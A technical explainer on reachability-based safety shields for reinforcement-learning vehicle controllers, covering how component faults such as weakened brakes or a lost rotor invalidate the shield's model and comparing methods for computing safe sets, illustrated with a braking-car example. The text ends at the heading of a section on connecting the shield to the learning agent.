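# Safe reinforcement learning with reachability-based shields for reconfiguring vehicle control after faults

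## What a reachability shield does and how a fault can invalidate it

A shield, often called a safety filter, is a runtime component that sits between a controller and the vehicle it drives. At every control step it checks the action the controller proposes, and it corrects or replaces any action after which no later control could be guaranteed to prevent a failure. Engineers want shields mainly for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. These controllers can perform very well, but the training method does not rule out a rare, disastrous action. A reachability shield identifies unacceptable actions using reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can enter and the states it can avoid.

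That computation needs a model of the vehicle. When a brake loses pressure, a rotor stops or a sensor drifts, the model no longer matches the vehicle, but the shield keeps applying the old limits. Reconfiguration means changing the model, the shield, the backup controller or the policy to suit what the vehicle can still do, usually while it is moving.

### States, controls and policies

A car approaches a stationary obstacle on a straight road at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can only brake. Its state consists of the gap *d* to the obstacle and the speed *v*. The control is the braking command. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, and a disturbance is anything else that affects the state, such as a gust or a downhill slope. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the dynamics as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x is the state, u the control,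 w the disturbance and k the time step. Sensors measure the state with some noise. A policy is the rule, here a learned one, that maps the observed state to a control action.

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and uses these rewards to improve its policy. It seeks the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones weighted less.

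### Why a penalty does not rule out a crash

Subtracting a large penalty from the reward for each crash does not guarantee that an agent will avoid crashes, because the agent maximises expected reward, and a likely gain can outweigh a small chance of a crash. Suppose that braking late earns an extra reward *g* per trip but ends in a crash with probability *p*, and that each crash subtracts *C* from the reward. Braking late then changes the expected return by about *g* − *pC*, which is positive whenever *p* is below *g*/*C*. If *C* is 10,000 times *g*, a policy that crashes on one trip in 20,000 still scores better than a cautious one. A larger penalty lowers this threshold without bringing it to zero, and the agent has to crash, or have data from crashes, before it can learn from the penalty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes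 the same point about the trained agent: even after it stops exploring, a penalty gives no guarantee that it will never choose an unsafe action.

A constrained formulation moves crashes from the reward to a separate cost, whose expected total must stay within a budget. This also limits only the average. A budget of 0.001 crashes per trip permits an average of one crash in a thousand trips, and a budget of zero is hard to verify from data, since 1,000 trips without a crash are still compatible (at 95% confidence) with a crash rate of about 3 in 1,000. Schoellig and colleagues therefore class such constraints as soft, and they list no intrinsic safety guarantee for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics.

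Learned controllers for damaged vehicles have the same limitation. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that adapts in flight to weakened actuators. The controller succeeded in 95% of simulated trials, compared with 86% for existing adaptation methods, but it still failed in the remaining 5%.

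### Safe sets and reachability

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They adapted an earlier proposal in which a shield enforces the safety properties of a reactive system, one that responds continually to inputs, at run time. Their shield enforces a formal safety specification during both training and use, and interferes as little as possible. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions or correct the action the agent picks. A shield has to look ahead, as their example of a car heading for a cliff shows. The car must slow down long before the edge, because the shield has to keep it out of every state from which going over is unavoidable.

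Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shields on a coarse model with finitely many states, but a vehicle's speed and position vary continuously. Control theory has equivalent concepts for continuous states. The failure set contains the states that the vehicle must never enter, which in the example are those with no gap left and some speed remaining. The safe set contains the states from which some control keeps the vehicle out of the failure set under every modelled disturbance. With 8 m/s² of braking, a car at 20 m/s needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, so at that speed it is in the safe set only if the gap is at least 25 m. At the same speed with a gap of 20 m, the car is in neither set, because it has not yet hit anything but can no longer stop in time.

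Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, define the safe set as the largest control invariant set that avoids failure under all disturbances within an assumed bound. A set is control invariant if some admissible control can keep the state inside it forever. The shield can therefore let the policy do anything well inside the safe set, and the backup controller, which brakes the car fully, must take over only at the boundary. The shield locates the boundary with a value function, which gives the smallest margin to failure that the best control can guarantee from a state. For the car, this is *V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the strongest available braking. At 40 m and 20 m/s, *V* is 15 m. The intervention rate is the share of control steps at which the shield changes the policy's action.

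Fisac and colleagues showed that such a shield can protect a vehicle even from an untrained policy. They started a quadrotor in mid-air with every weight of its learned vertical controller set to zero, so it began to fall. At the boundary of the safe set, the shield commanded full thrust and the quadrotor levelled out just above the floor. The shield had to intervene continually for a while, which slowed learning because flight data gathered under the override carried little information about the policy's own commands. After about a minute, the quadrotor was roughly following its reference path, and it never crashed.

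Reachability analysis can run forwards or backwards in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) works backwards from the failure set, repeatedly adding the states from which failure has become unavoidable until only safe states remain outside. The states collected for a given time horizon form the backward reachable tube, from which no control can rule out failure within that time. For the car at 20 m/s, the 1 s tube covers gaps up to 16 m, the distance the car travels in one second of full braking. The 2.5 s tube covers gaps up to 25 m, and longer horizons do not enlarge it because the car has stopped by then.

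A forward computation starts from where the vehicle is. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the forward reachable set as all the states a system can reach at a later time from a set of starting states when the controls are unknown. If the car is 40 m from the obstacle and its braking is anywhere between zero and full, it will be 20 to 24 m away one second later. The safety check then tests whether any of the reachable states are undesirable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) implemented such a check on an embedded vehicle computer, although reachability methods have traditionally run offline because of the computation they require.

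Computers can seldom represent these sets exactly, so a shield needs approximations that err toward caution. It needs an inner approximation of the safe set, which is guaranteed to lie within the true set, and an outer approximation of the forward reachable set, which is guaranteed to contain the true set.

### What changes when a component fails

If a fault halves the car's braking force, the car decelerates at 4 m/s² and needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. At a gap of 40 m, the old value function still gives +15 m, but the true value is −10 m, so the shield classifies the state as safe when the car can no longer stop in time. Braking immediately with the remaining force would reduce the impact speed to about 9 m/s. The old shield instead lets the policy keep driving until the gap is 25 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

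Correcting the braking figure alone may not fix the shield, because the time horizon may also be too short. Computing backward over 2.5 s is enough for the healthy car, but the damaged car takes 5 s to stop. With the new braking figure and the old horizon, the tube extends only 37.5 m, and the shield would still treat the car as safe at 40 m.

A vehicle's control authority is the range of forces, moments or rates that its actuators can still produce. A fault parameter is a number that describes the damage, here 0.5, the fraction of braking force that remains. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) lists four things that may change after deployment and so undermine a safety analysis: the dynamics, the control authority, the external disturbances and the surrounding environment. A fault can alter the first three, as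 well as the observations.

The brake failure changes the control limits, and the loss of a rotor changes them more severely. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) cites the established result that a quadrotor with one dead rotor can still control its altitude and position but can no longer control its yaw (its rotation about the vertical axis). When the dynamics change, the same command has a different effect. If the car weighs 30% more and the brakes produce the same force, the stopping distance grows from 25 m to 32.5 m. *CAPABLE* (2026), which concerns robot arms with failed joints, describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The fault replaces one set of transition probabilities with another, and the policy, which does not observe the fault, has to infer it from the effects of its actions. A steady disturbance that the model omits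 and that reduces the car's deceleration by 1 m/s² adds about 3.6 m to the original 25 m.

A sensor fault gives the shield the wrong position for the vehicle relative to the true safe set, which the fault does not change. If the range sensor reads 5 m too long, the shield calls for full braking when the sensor reads 25 m but the true gap is 20 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s even with fully working brakes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the policy and safeguard often share a power supply or a state estimator, whose failure can disable both.

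Two hardware experiments show that a working shield can fail when its model is outdated, with wind standing in for a broken part. Fisac and colleagues aimed a fan at a quadrotor whose safety analysis allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 2 m/s². The stabilising controllers used extra control authority against the airflow, which also disturbed the vertical motion, and the shielded quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground. In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) flew a small quadrotor past an obstacle in wind from a fan. A safety filter with a fixed model let the quadrotor cross the safety boundary in six of eight flights, while a filter that kept updating its model never let it cross.

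### Passive and active fault tolerance

Passive fault tolerance uses one controller and one shield for all the faults that the designer expects. The car would always drive as though it had only half its braking force, so at 20 m/s it would begin to slow 50 m from where it must stop. This approach needs no fault detector, but it makes the car brake earlier than necessary when the brakes are healthy. It also covers only the faults in the design. With 40% of the braking force left, the car would need 62.5 m to stop, so 50 m would be too short.

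Active fault tolerance detects a fault and then reconfigures the controller. A healthy car may wait to brake until the gap is 25 m, and the 50 m limit applies only once the fault is known. Safety therefore depends on the detection delay, the time from the start of the fault until the shield acts on a model that includes it. If the brakes weaken at a gap of 60 m, the car has 10 m left before it must brake, or half a second at 20 m/s.

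Faster detection cannot remove all of the risk. A car that uses its full 25 m allowance passes through states that are safe with healthy brakes but make a crash unavoidable with damaged ones. It is in these states from 50 m until it stops 3.75 s later. If the fault occurs in that interval, even instant detection can only make the crash less severe. An active design therefore carries a small risk in exchange for ordinary performance. Whether that is wise depends on how often the fault occurs and how much the wider margin would reduce performance.

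AL-Sunni and colleagues illustrate how caution can keep a vehicle from completing its task. In their simulated course for a quadrotor with changing wind and an unknown payload, a filter built for worst-case wind and drag stayed safe in all 26 runs but never reached the goal, because it flew the vehicle out of the arena. Their adaptive filter stayed safe and reached the goal every time. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of adaptation, since the worst-case filter could adjust only the total thrust, while the adaptive one could also tilt the vehicle around obstacles. Designs between these two are possible, because the adaptive filter has a tolerance setting that makes it guard against more of the candidate models that fit recent data, up to all of them.

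### The steps in order

For the car, an active design with a learned policy involves seven steps:

1. Compute the safe set of the healthy car, and perhaps those of cars with the likeliest faults.
2. Shield the policy, during training and on the road.
3. Detect the fault, for instance by comparing the measured deceleration with the commanded one, and estimate how much braking remains.
4. Update the safe set and the backup controller.
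5. Recover the car if it is already outside the new safe set, or limit the harm if it cannot get back.
6. Retrain the policy, which learned its habits on a car with full brakes.
7. Test the whole sequence, including faults that arrive at bad moments.

Researchers have demonstrated several of these steps together, though seldom on hardware and, it seems, never all at once. The closest test to combining them all is another quadrotor flight by Fisac and colleagues. A learning policy flew under a reachability shield while the system checked its model against measurements and recomputed the safe set from flight data. The first recomputed set was too permissive, but the online check caught the error and overrode the policy until a better set was ready. However, nothing on the vehicle broke, and each recomputation took about 2 s for a model with only two state variables. The car in the example travels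 40 m in that time. In the fan experiment, the same online check, once switched on, kept the quadrotor away from the disturbed air, but the researchers had turned recomputation off.

AL-Sunni and colleagues came closer to a sudden fault by cutting a swinging payload loose in flight. Their filter uses data from the last three control steps, about 0.06 s, to pick the best of 250,000 candidate models. However, it protected a conventional controller and relied on a barrier function, which keeps the state inside a chosen set without computing the largest safe one. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) monitored a learned robot policy in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. Their statistical alarm triggered a predefined intervention and reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the data it collects can be used later to update the barrier or the policy. This alarm, too, tests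 a barrier rather than a reachable set.

Online updates of reachable sets have mostly been tested in simulation. Borquez and colleagues prepare a family of sets in advance and look up the right one when conditions change. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) speeds up the recomputation by a factor of ten or more on simulated quadcopters. The open literature contains no hardware test in which a component fails and a learned policy, a reachability shield, a fault detector and an online update of the safe set all have to work together, although an unpublished or obscure one may well exist.

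## Computing the set of safe states

The first of the seven steps is to compute the safe set of the healthy vehicle. Engineers can solve backward for the value function over the whole state space, compute forward the growing set of states the vehicle could reach under one plan, or divide the state space into cells and delete those that lead to failure. When the state has too many variables for the backward computation, a neural network can approximate the value function, but the guarantee is lost. The braking car can be solved by hand, so it can be used to check each method.

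### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from a margin function ℓ(*x*), which is positive outside the failure set, zero on its boundary and negative inside. For collision avoidance, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, minus any required clearance. For the car, the margin is the gap *d*. It does not depend on speed, so a car 20 m from the obstacle has a margin of 20 m whether it is parked or moving at 20 m/s.

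The value function adds the dynamics by way of a game. The control tries to keep the smallest future margin as large as possible, and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible. In discrete time, with a horizon of *N* steps, the value follows from a recursion that runs backward from the last step:

*V*(*x*, *N*) = ℓ(*x*)

*V*(*x*, *k*) = min{ ℓ(*x*), max over *u* of min over *w* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*), *k* + 1) }

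The inner part looks one step ahead. For each control *u*, it finds the disturbance *w* that gives the lowest value, then picks the control with the highest of these worst-case values. The outer minimum includes the present margin, so a vehicle that passes through an obstacle and comes out on the far side still has a negative value. Because the minimum over *w* sits inside the maximum over *u*, the disturbance can depend on the control. This is pessimistic for wind, which does not react to the control, but as Derajić notes, a guarantee that holds against such a disturbance also holds against any disturbance chosen with less information about the control.

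For the car at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m and steps of one second, the value with no look-ahead is the margin, 20 m. With one second of look-ahead, the best control is full braking at 8 m/s², which uses up 16 m and leaves a value of 4 m. The value is −4 m with two seconds of look-ahead. From three seconds on it stays at −5 m because the car has stopped, so the recursion has converged.

The same reasoning gives the car's value function from the previous section, *V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). Under constant full braking *a*, the gap after *t* seconds is *d* − *vt* + *at*²/2. It shrinks until the car stops at *t* = *v*/*a*, when it equals *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). Weaker braking at any moment leaves a smaller final gap, so full braking maximizes it. If a downhill slope can reduce the deceleration by up to 1 m/s², the worst disturbance applies the full reduction throughout, and *a* becomes *a* − 1.

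Most solvers work in continuous time, where the recursion becomes a differential equation. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, writes it as

min{ ∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *u* of min over *w* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*), ℓ(*x*) − *V* } = 0,

where ∇*V* is the gradient of the value with respect to the state. The product ∇*V* · *f* is the rate at which the value changes as the vehicle moves, and the safe control is whichever *u* makes that rate largest under the worst disturbance. For the car the gradient is (1, −*v*/*a*), the gap changes at −*v* and the speed at −*u*, so the rate is −*v*(1 − *u*/*a*). Full braking brings it to zero and so preserves whatever margin remains. Half braking at 20 m/s loses 10 m of value every second, and coasting loses 20. A shield therefore gets two things from one function. The sign of *V* tells it when to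 act, and the gradient tells it what to do.

### The cost of a grid and of a clock

Few vehicles have a formula for *V*, so a solver stores its value at the points of a grid and repeats the update until the values almost stop changing. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two variables need 10⁴ points. A model with six variables needs 10¹², which takes 4 terabytes for a single copy of *V* at four bytes per number. Borquez's example has three variables, the position and heading of a small wheeled robot, and his grid of 101 × 281 × 181 has about 5.1 million points.

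The solver must also run again whenever the problem changes. Derajić considers the computation too demanding to repeat for every newly observed environment, and a fault changes the problem just as a new obstacle does. Making a fault parameter an extra input to *V* lets the solver do the work beforehand, but adds a dimension if the solver uses a grid. Warm starts, which begin from the old solution, save some time.

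The exact solution gives the largest possible safe set, along with a control that keeps the vehicle inside it against every modelled disturbance. A numerical solution gives a slightly weaker guarantee because *V* often has creases, for instance where swerving left or right is equally good, and *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) points out that even high-order grid schemes lose accuracy there.

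The continuous-time guarantee has a larger gap when a computer applies the control at intervals, because it assumes that the shield can act at the instant *V* reaches zero. If the shield checks every 0.1 s, a car coasting at 20 m/s covers 2 m between checks and can cross the 25 m boundary before the shield detects it. To compute how much earlier the shield must act, Borquez treats the backward reachable tube as a new failure set and assumes that both the control and the disturbance push the system towards it for one control interval. For the car, this moves the trigger from 25 m to 27 m.

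He tested the correction in simulation on the wheeled robot, which moved at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles under a controller designed to ignore them. With the original boundary, between 5 and 11 of every 100 runs avoided collisions, depending on the control interval. With the expanded boundary, 67 of every 100 avoided collisions at an interval of 0.1 s, and 82 to 86 did at intervals of 0.2 to 0.4 s.

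That is a great improvement but not a guarantee of safety, although the paper offers a proof of one. The proof assumes that a robot between the two boundaries can always be steered clear of the inner one, which is true only if the safe control can change at any moment. This assumption fails for a robot that has to reverse its steering halfway through an interval, and Borquez attributes the remaining collisions to this. A braking car would not have the problem, because its best control is constant. The grid may also have contributed, since its points were 20 mm apart and the median collision under the expanded boundary was 6 to 16 mm deep. A designer who needs the guarantee can solve the discrete recursion directly, holding each control for a full interval and checking the margin between samples, but Borquez notes that few existing tools support this.

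### Following a plan forward as a set

A forward computation avoids the grid because it covers only one plan from one starting point. It usually stores the set of possible states as a zonotope, a symmetric polytope defined by a centre *c* and a list of vectors *g*₁, …, *g*ₚ called generators. The zonotope contains every point *c* + α₁*g*₁ + … + αₚ*g*ₚ with each factor αᵢ between −1 and 1. A linear step of the dynamics multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, and a new source of uncertainty adds generators to the list. With *n* state variables, a step takes about *n*²*p* multiplications. For 12 variables and 100 generators that is 14,400, whereas a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²⁴ points.

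Suppose the car measures its gap as 40 ± 0.5 m and its speed as 20 ± 0.2 m/s. It plans to brake fully at 8 m/s², but the real deceleration may differ by up to 0.5 m/s² in each half-second step. The first zonotope has its centre at (40, 20) and the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.2). After half a second, the centre is at (31, 16). The generator for the gap error is unchanged, but the one for the speed error becomes (−0.1, 0.2) because a faster car closes more of the gap. The braking error adds a third generator, about (0.06, −0.25). The gap now lies within about 0.66 m of 31 m.

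After five steps, the centre of the set is at rest with a gap of 15 m, and the uncertainty in the gap has grown to 2.56 m. The weakest-braking car in the set is still moving at 1.45 m/s and needs another 0.14 m to stop. In the worst case, the car stops 12.3 m short of the obstacle, so the shield can accept the plan. For a measured initial gap of 27 m, the same calculation gives −0.7 m, so the shield rejects the plan, even though the formula without uncertainty would give +2 m.

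The obstacle check takes just as little computation. If the obstacle lies in a half-space *a* · *x* ≤ *b*, the whole zonotope is clear of it when *a* · *c* minus the sum of all |*a* · *g*ᵢ| exceeds *b*. If an obstacle has several flat sides, the set only needs to lie entirely beyond one of them. The sets must also cover the whole interval between time steps, because otherwise a fast vehicle could pass through a thin wall between two steps without the check detecting it.

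Under nonlinear dynamics, the reachable set can become non-convex, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) approximate the dynamics with a polynomial plus a bounded error and store the result as a polynomial zonotope, which allows products of factors. They compute the set for all available actions at once. In their worked example, one coordinate after one second is 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂, where α₁ and α₂ encode the action. An ordinary zonotope would have to replace the last term with a new generator, losing that term's dependence on the action. Because the polynomial zonotope keeps this dependence, substituting an action's values for α₁ and α₂ gives the set reachable under that action. Noise has its own independent factors, and an action counts as safe only if the set avoids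 the obstacle for all their values.

Their benchmarks have between 4 and 10 state variables, and they also ran the shield on a small racing car. To save time online, they compute sets in advance for regions of starting states, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the dimension. Symmetry greatly reduces this number, because a car moves the same way whatever its position and heading. The three-dimensional quadrotor, with 10 variables, needed a single set, whereas the planar one, with only 6, needed 256.

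Reachable sets that stay clear of obstacles over a finite horizon do not guarantee safety beyond it. With a 2 s horizon and a 24.5 m gap, for example, a car braking fully from 20 m/s ends the horizon 0.5 m from the obstacle, still moving at 4 m/s. It needs 1 m to stop, so it will crash even though every set was clear. The horizons in Kochdumper and colleagues' benchmarks run from 0.5 to 3 s, and their basic constraint applies only up to the end of the horizon, so a permanent guarantee needs a condition on how the plan ends.

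Derajić states the standard condition that the last set must lie inside a control invariant set for which the vehicle has a known controller. For a car among stationary obstacles, standing still satisfies this condition. The shield then accepts a new plan only if it ends in a verified stop, and it keeps the last accepted plan in memory. If the next proposal fails the check, or the check takes too long, the vehicle continues with the old plan, which still ends in a stop. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs another maneuver that it can sustain, such as a level circle clear of terrain. A fault may rule out these options too, since a car without brake pressure, for example, cannot be relied on to stay still on a hill.

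The guarantee holds if the model is accurate and the noise stays within its assumed bounds, but it covers only the plans that the shield has checked. The states from which the shield finds a safe plan form an inner approximation of the safe set, and poorly chosen candidate plans make this approximation small. For example, a shield that tests only straight-line braking will reject a state from which the vehicle could stay safe only by swerving.

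### Deleting actions and states on a finite abstraction

If there are finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the safe set by elimination. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, describe the setting as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks one of its possible successors. The algorithm first removes the failure states. It then deletes every action that could lead to a removed state, removes every state that has no action left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This process ends because there are finitely many states and actions to remove. The surviving actions form the maximally permissive shield, which forbids an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

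A toy version of the car shows why one round is not enough. The gap is a whole number of cells, the speed is in cells per step, and at each step the car either coasts or slows by one before it moves. Reaching gap 0 is a crash. At gap 1 and speed 2, both actions crash, so the first round removes that state. At gap 3 and speed 3, coasting crashes at once, while braking leads to gap 1 and speed 2. The first round keeps this state because braking avoids an immediate crash, but the second round removes it because braking leads to a state that has already been removed. At gap 4 and speed 3, the car can brake through gap 2 to a stop at gap 1, so that state remains in the safe set.

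The drawback is again the number of states. Cano and colleagues also treat limits on acceleration and jerk when the state holds only positions, so the shield has to store earlier positions. A limit on acceleration involves three successive positions, so 100 possible positions give about a million histories. Their algorithm needs only the last two positions, which reduces this to about 10,000 histories.

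Unlike the toy car, a real vehicle has continuous states. When these are divided into cells, the states in one cell do not all move to the same next cell. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) therefore count a transition from one cell to another if at least one state in the first can reach a state in the second. They prove that a shield that is safe on this abstraction is also safe on the continuous system.

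Applying the rule takes a lot of computation. For a bouncing ball, which has only two state variables, Brorholt and colleagues used 3.6 million cells, and a verified computation of the transitions took 41 hours. Simulating a few evenly spaced points from each cell instead took 19 minutes. However, sampling can miss a transition, so the resulting shield is, in their words, "not necessarily safe". On a coarser grid with two sample points per dimension, they found a run in which the shield failed. With four, they found no failure in a million test episodes under random actions, which is good statistical evidence of safety but does not prove it.

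### A test case: Rastgoftar's hypersonic vehicle

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies the elimination algorithm to an aircraft cruising at 2,500 m/s and 35 km altitude. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The 20 actions combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. Hard limits apply to dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air), load factor, heating and Mach number. Rastgoftar divides the states into roughly 10⁴ cells, prunes them, and trains the policy by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each cell and action. Only the surviving actions are used to choose what to do and to update the table.

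He states that the surviving actions guarantee forward invariance, meaning that a vehicle that starts in the surviving cells never leaves them. This is true by construction within the abstraction, but it does not follow for the aircraft, because his definitions test only one representative state per cell. Brorholt and colleagues found a failure even with two sample points per dimension in each cell.

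The braking car shows how this can fail. Suppose each cell spans 5 m by 5 m/s and the control step is 0.1 s. The cell with gaps from 10 to 15 m and speeds from 20 to 25 m/s has its midpoint at 12.5 m and 22.5 m/s. One step of full braking moves the midpoint to about 10.3 m and 21.7 m/s, which is still in the same cell. The pruning therefore keeps the cell, because full braking breaks no limit and leads to a surviving cell, namely itself. But a car at the midpoint needs almost 32 m to stop, and no car starting anywhere in the cell can stop within its gap.

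In describing the simulation, Rastgoftar mentions a stricter pruning that also removes cells that cannot reach a goal set. This would remove this cell, but also safe cells whose midpoint moves too slowly to leave the cell in one step. It would still test only one state in each cell.

The cells in the study are probably coarse. If each of the four variables is divided into the same number of intervals, 10⁴ cells means ten intervals per variable. Even a grid that covered only the study's "safety box", the region within 8 km of altitude, 800 m/s and 5° of the cruise condition, would have cells 1.6 km high and 160 m/s wide. In a standard atmosphere, the dynamic pressure at the low, fast corner of such a cell is about 45% higher than at the high, slow corner. Checking only the midpoint therefore cannot establish that the whole cell respects a pressure limit, unless the pressure at the midpoint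 is far from that limit.

The simulation does little to settle whether the invariance holds. Rastgoftar takes one flight as a demonstration of it. The flight starts with the flight-path angle outside the safety box, returns to the box and stays there without breaking a hard limit. But the shield does not enforce the box. The aircraft may leave it at any time, and only the reward encourages it to return, so it stays inside because of the learned policy. The pruning also assumes an exact model without disturbances, and Rastgoftar leaves uncertainty to future work. The training procedure resets episodes that break a hard limit, which true invariance would make unnecessary, although he does not report that any episode needed a reset.

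Replacing his test with the any-state rule would repair the argument but require much finer cells. One step of full braking slows the car by 0.8 m/s. In a cell 5 m/s wide, some states always remain in the same speed range while others move to a smaller gap, so in the abstraction the car might never slow down. The algorithm would then delete every cell in which the car is moving. To avoid this, the speed cells have to be narrower than 0.8 m/s or the control steps longer. Brorholt and colleagues got a similarly pessimistic result when they used a coarser time step in the verified computation. After 24 hours, it classified even the starting state as unsafe.

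*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on the value over each cell, using a limit on how quickly nearby states can move apart. The algorithm splits only the cells where these bounds don't settle whether the cell is safe. Most of these cells lie along the boundary of the safe set, so this should save a lot of computation, although the boundary has more cells in higher dimensions. The bounds hold for systems without disturbances.

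### Neural approximations of the value function

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training doesn't require the correct values in advance, because it samples random states and times, inserts the network's output into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and reduces the residual, the amount by which the equation fails to hold. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that memory and training effort depend mainly on how complicated the value function is, and much less on the number of state variables.

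*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) writes the value as *V*(*x*, *t*) = ℓ(*x*) + (*T* − *t*) Π(*x*, *t*), where Π is the network and *T* is the end of the horizon. The second term is zero at *t* = *T*, so the value there equals the margin ℓ(*x*) exactly, as the recursion requires, whatever the network has learned. Training starts near *T* and gradually moves back in time, much like the recursion.

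The states where such a network outputs zero do not form a certified boundary. Training reduces the average residual at sampled points, and this average can be small even if the error is large in a region the samples missed. A million random samples in six dimensions are only about as dense as a grid with ten points per axis. Errors matter most where *V* is near zero, because there they can change whether a state is classified as safe. If the true value is −1 m and the network overestimates it by 2 m, the shield receives +1 m and does not intervene. Statistical tests can estimate how often such errors occur but cannot rule them out.

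A learned value function can classify a state correctly by its sign but still have the wrong gradient, which is used to choose the control. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) trained DeepReach on an area 8.6 times larger than the standard 8 × 8 m rooms without increasing the training budget. Of the states that the network classed as safe, 99.3% were safe, but the vehicle collided from 13% of them when it followed the control derived from the same network. A shield built on this network would usually recognise danger in time but quite often take the wrong evasive action. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a learned safe set unless the shield has a separate backup controller that someone has checked.

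*CARe* certifies the approximation by proving that the residual stays below some ε at every state in the region of interest. This limits how far the network can be from the true value. Roughly, an error of at most ε per second can build up to at most ε*T* over *T* seconds. If the total error is at most 0.5 m, the states with a learned value above 0.5 m form an inner approximation of the safe set, and those above −0.5 m form an outer one. The proof is now the difficult part because it has to cover every state in a continuous region, whereas training needed only samples.

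Another method, from *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, builds caution into the network. It aims to keep the learned value below the true value at every state it classifies as safe, so that errors shrink the safe set instead of enlarging it. This property holds to within the tolerance of the underlying grid. In one quadrotor test, limited to obstacle-free regions where the exact answer is known, none of a million sampled states was wrongly classified as safe.

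Derajić's guarantee is weaker, but it holds however the networks are trained. His networks learn only a correction that cannot be negative, and they subtract it from the margin. The result can never exceed the margin, so no state inside a known obstacle counts as safe. For the car, the margin is *d* and the correction at 20 m/s should be 25 m. If a network learns 20 m instead, a gap of 22 m counts as safe even though the car cannot stop within it.

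Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has aimed to improve the training data, because training on the residual alone works poorly in high dimensions. *Boundary Sampling*, which says that DeepReach has difficulty with complex dynamics and constraints, concentrates the samples near the boundary of the safe set. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* describes methods that start training from the solutions of a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead and replans at every step.

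Derajić generates training values with a search that tries only the controls at the corners of the control limits. This is sufficient when the control enters the dynamics linearly and its limits form a polytope, because the maximum in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation then lies at a corner, as full braking does for the car. Restricting the search in this way allowed him to train safety functions for systems with up to 13 state variables. For robot arms, *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces the optimiser's objective, the smallest margin along a trajectory, with a sum of e^(−αℓ) over all moments. The smallest margin depends on only one moment and so gives the optimiser little information. The sum penalises the same violations more smoothly and led to more accurate values in the paper's experiments.

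Humanoid robots have still more variables, and there the preferred tool is reinforcement learning itself. *λ-Reachability* (2026) belongs to a line of work that learns the safety value from experience with a discounted form of the recursion. In its common version, without a disturbance, this reads

*V*(*x*) = (1 − γ) ℓ(*x*) + γ min{ ℓ(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(next state) },

with γ slightly below 1. Discounting makes repeated updates converge to one answer from any starting guess, which the undiscounted recursion does not ensure. But it also tilts the answer towards optimism. The right-hand side is never smaller than the undiscounted version, since it mixes in some of the present margin, and so a failure far in the future counts for less. Even a perfectly trained network would then place its zero level slightly outside the true safe set until γ reaches 1.

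A shield with a hard guarantee can still use a learned value function, provided that the guarantee comes from elsewhere. The network can propose an evasive plan, and a zonotope computation can check that plan from the current state through to a verified stop. If a network error makes the plan unsafe, the check fails and the vehicle continues with the last plan that passed. Network errors then reduce performance, while safety depends on the vehicle model and its noise bounds, which a fault changes.

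## Connecting the shield to the learning agent

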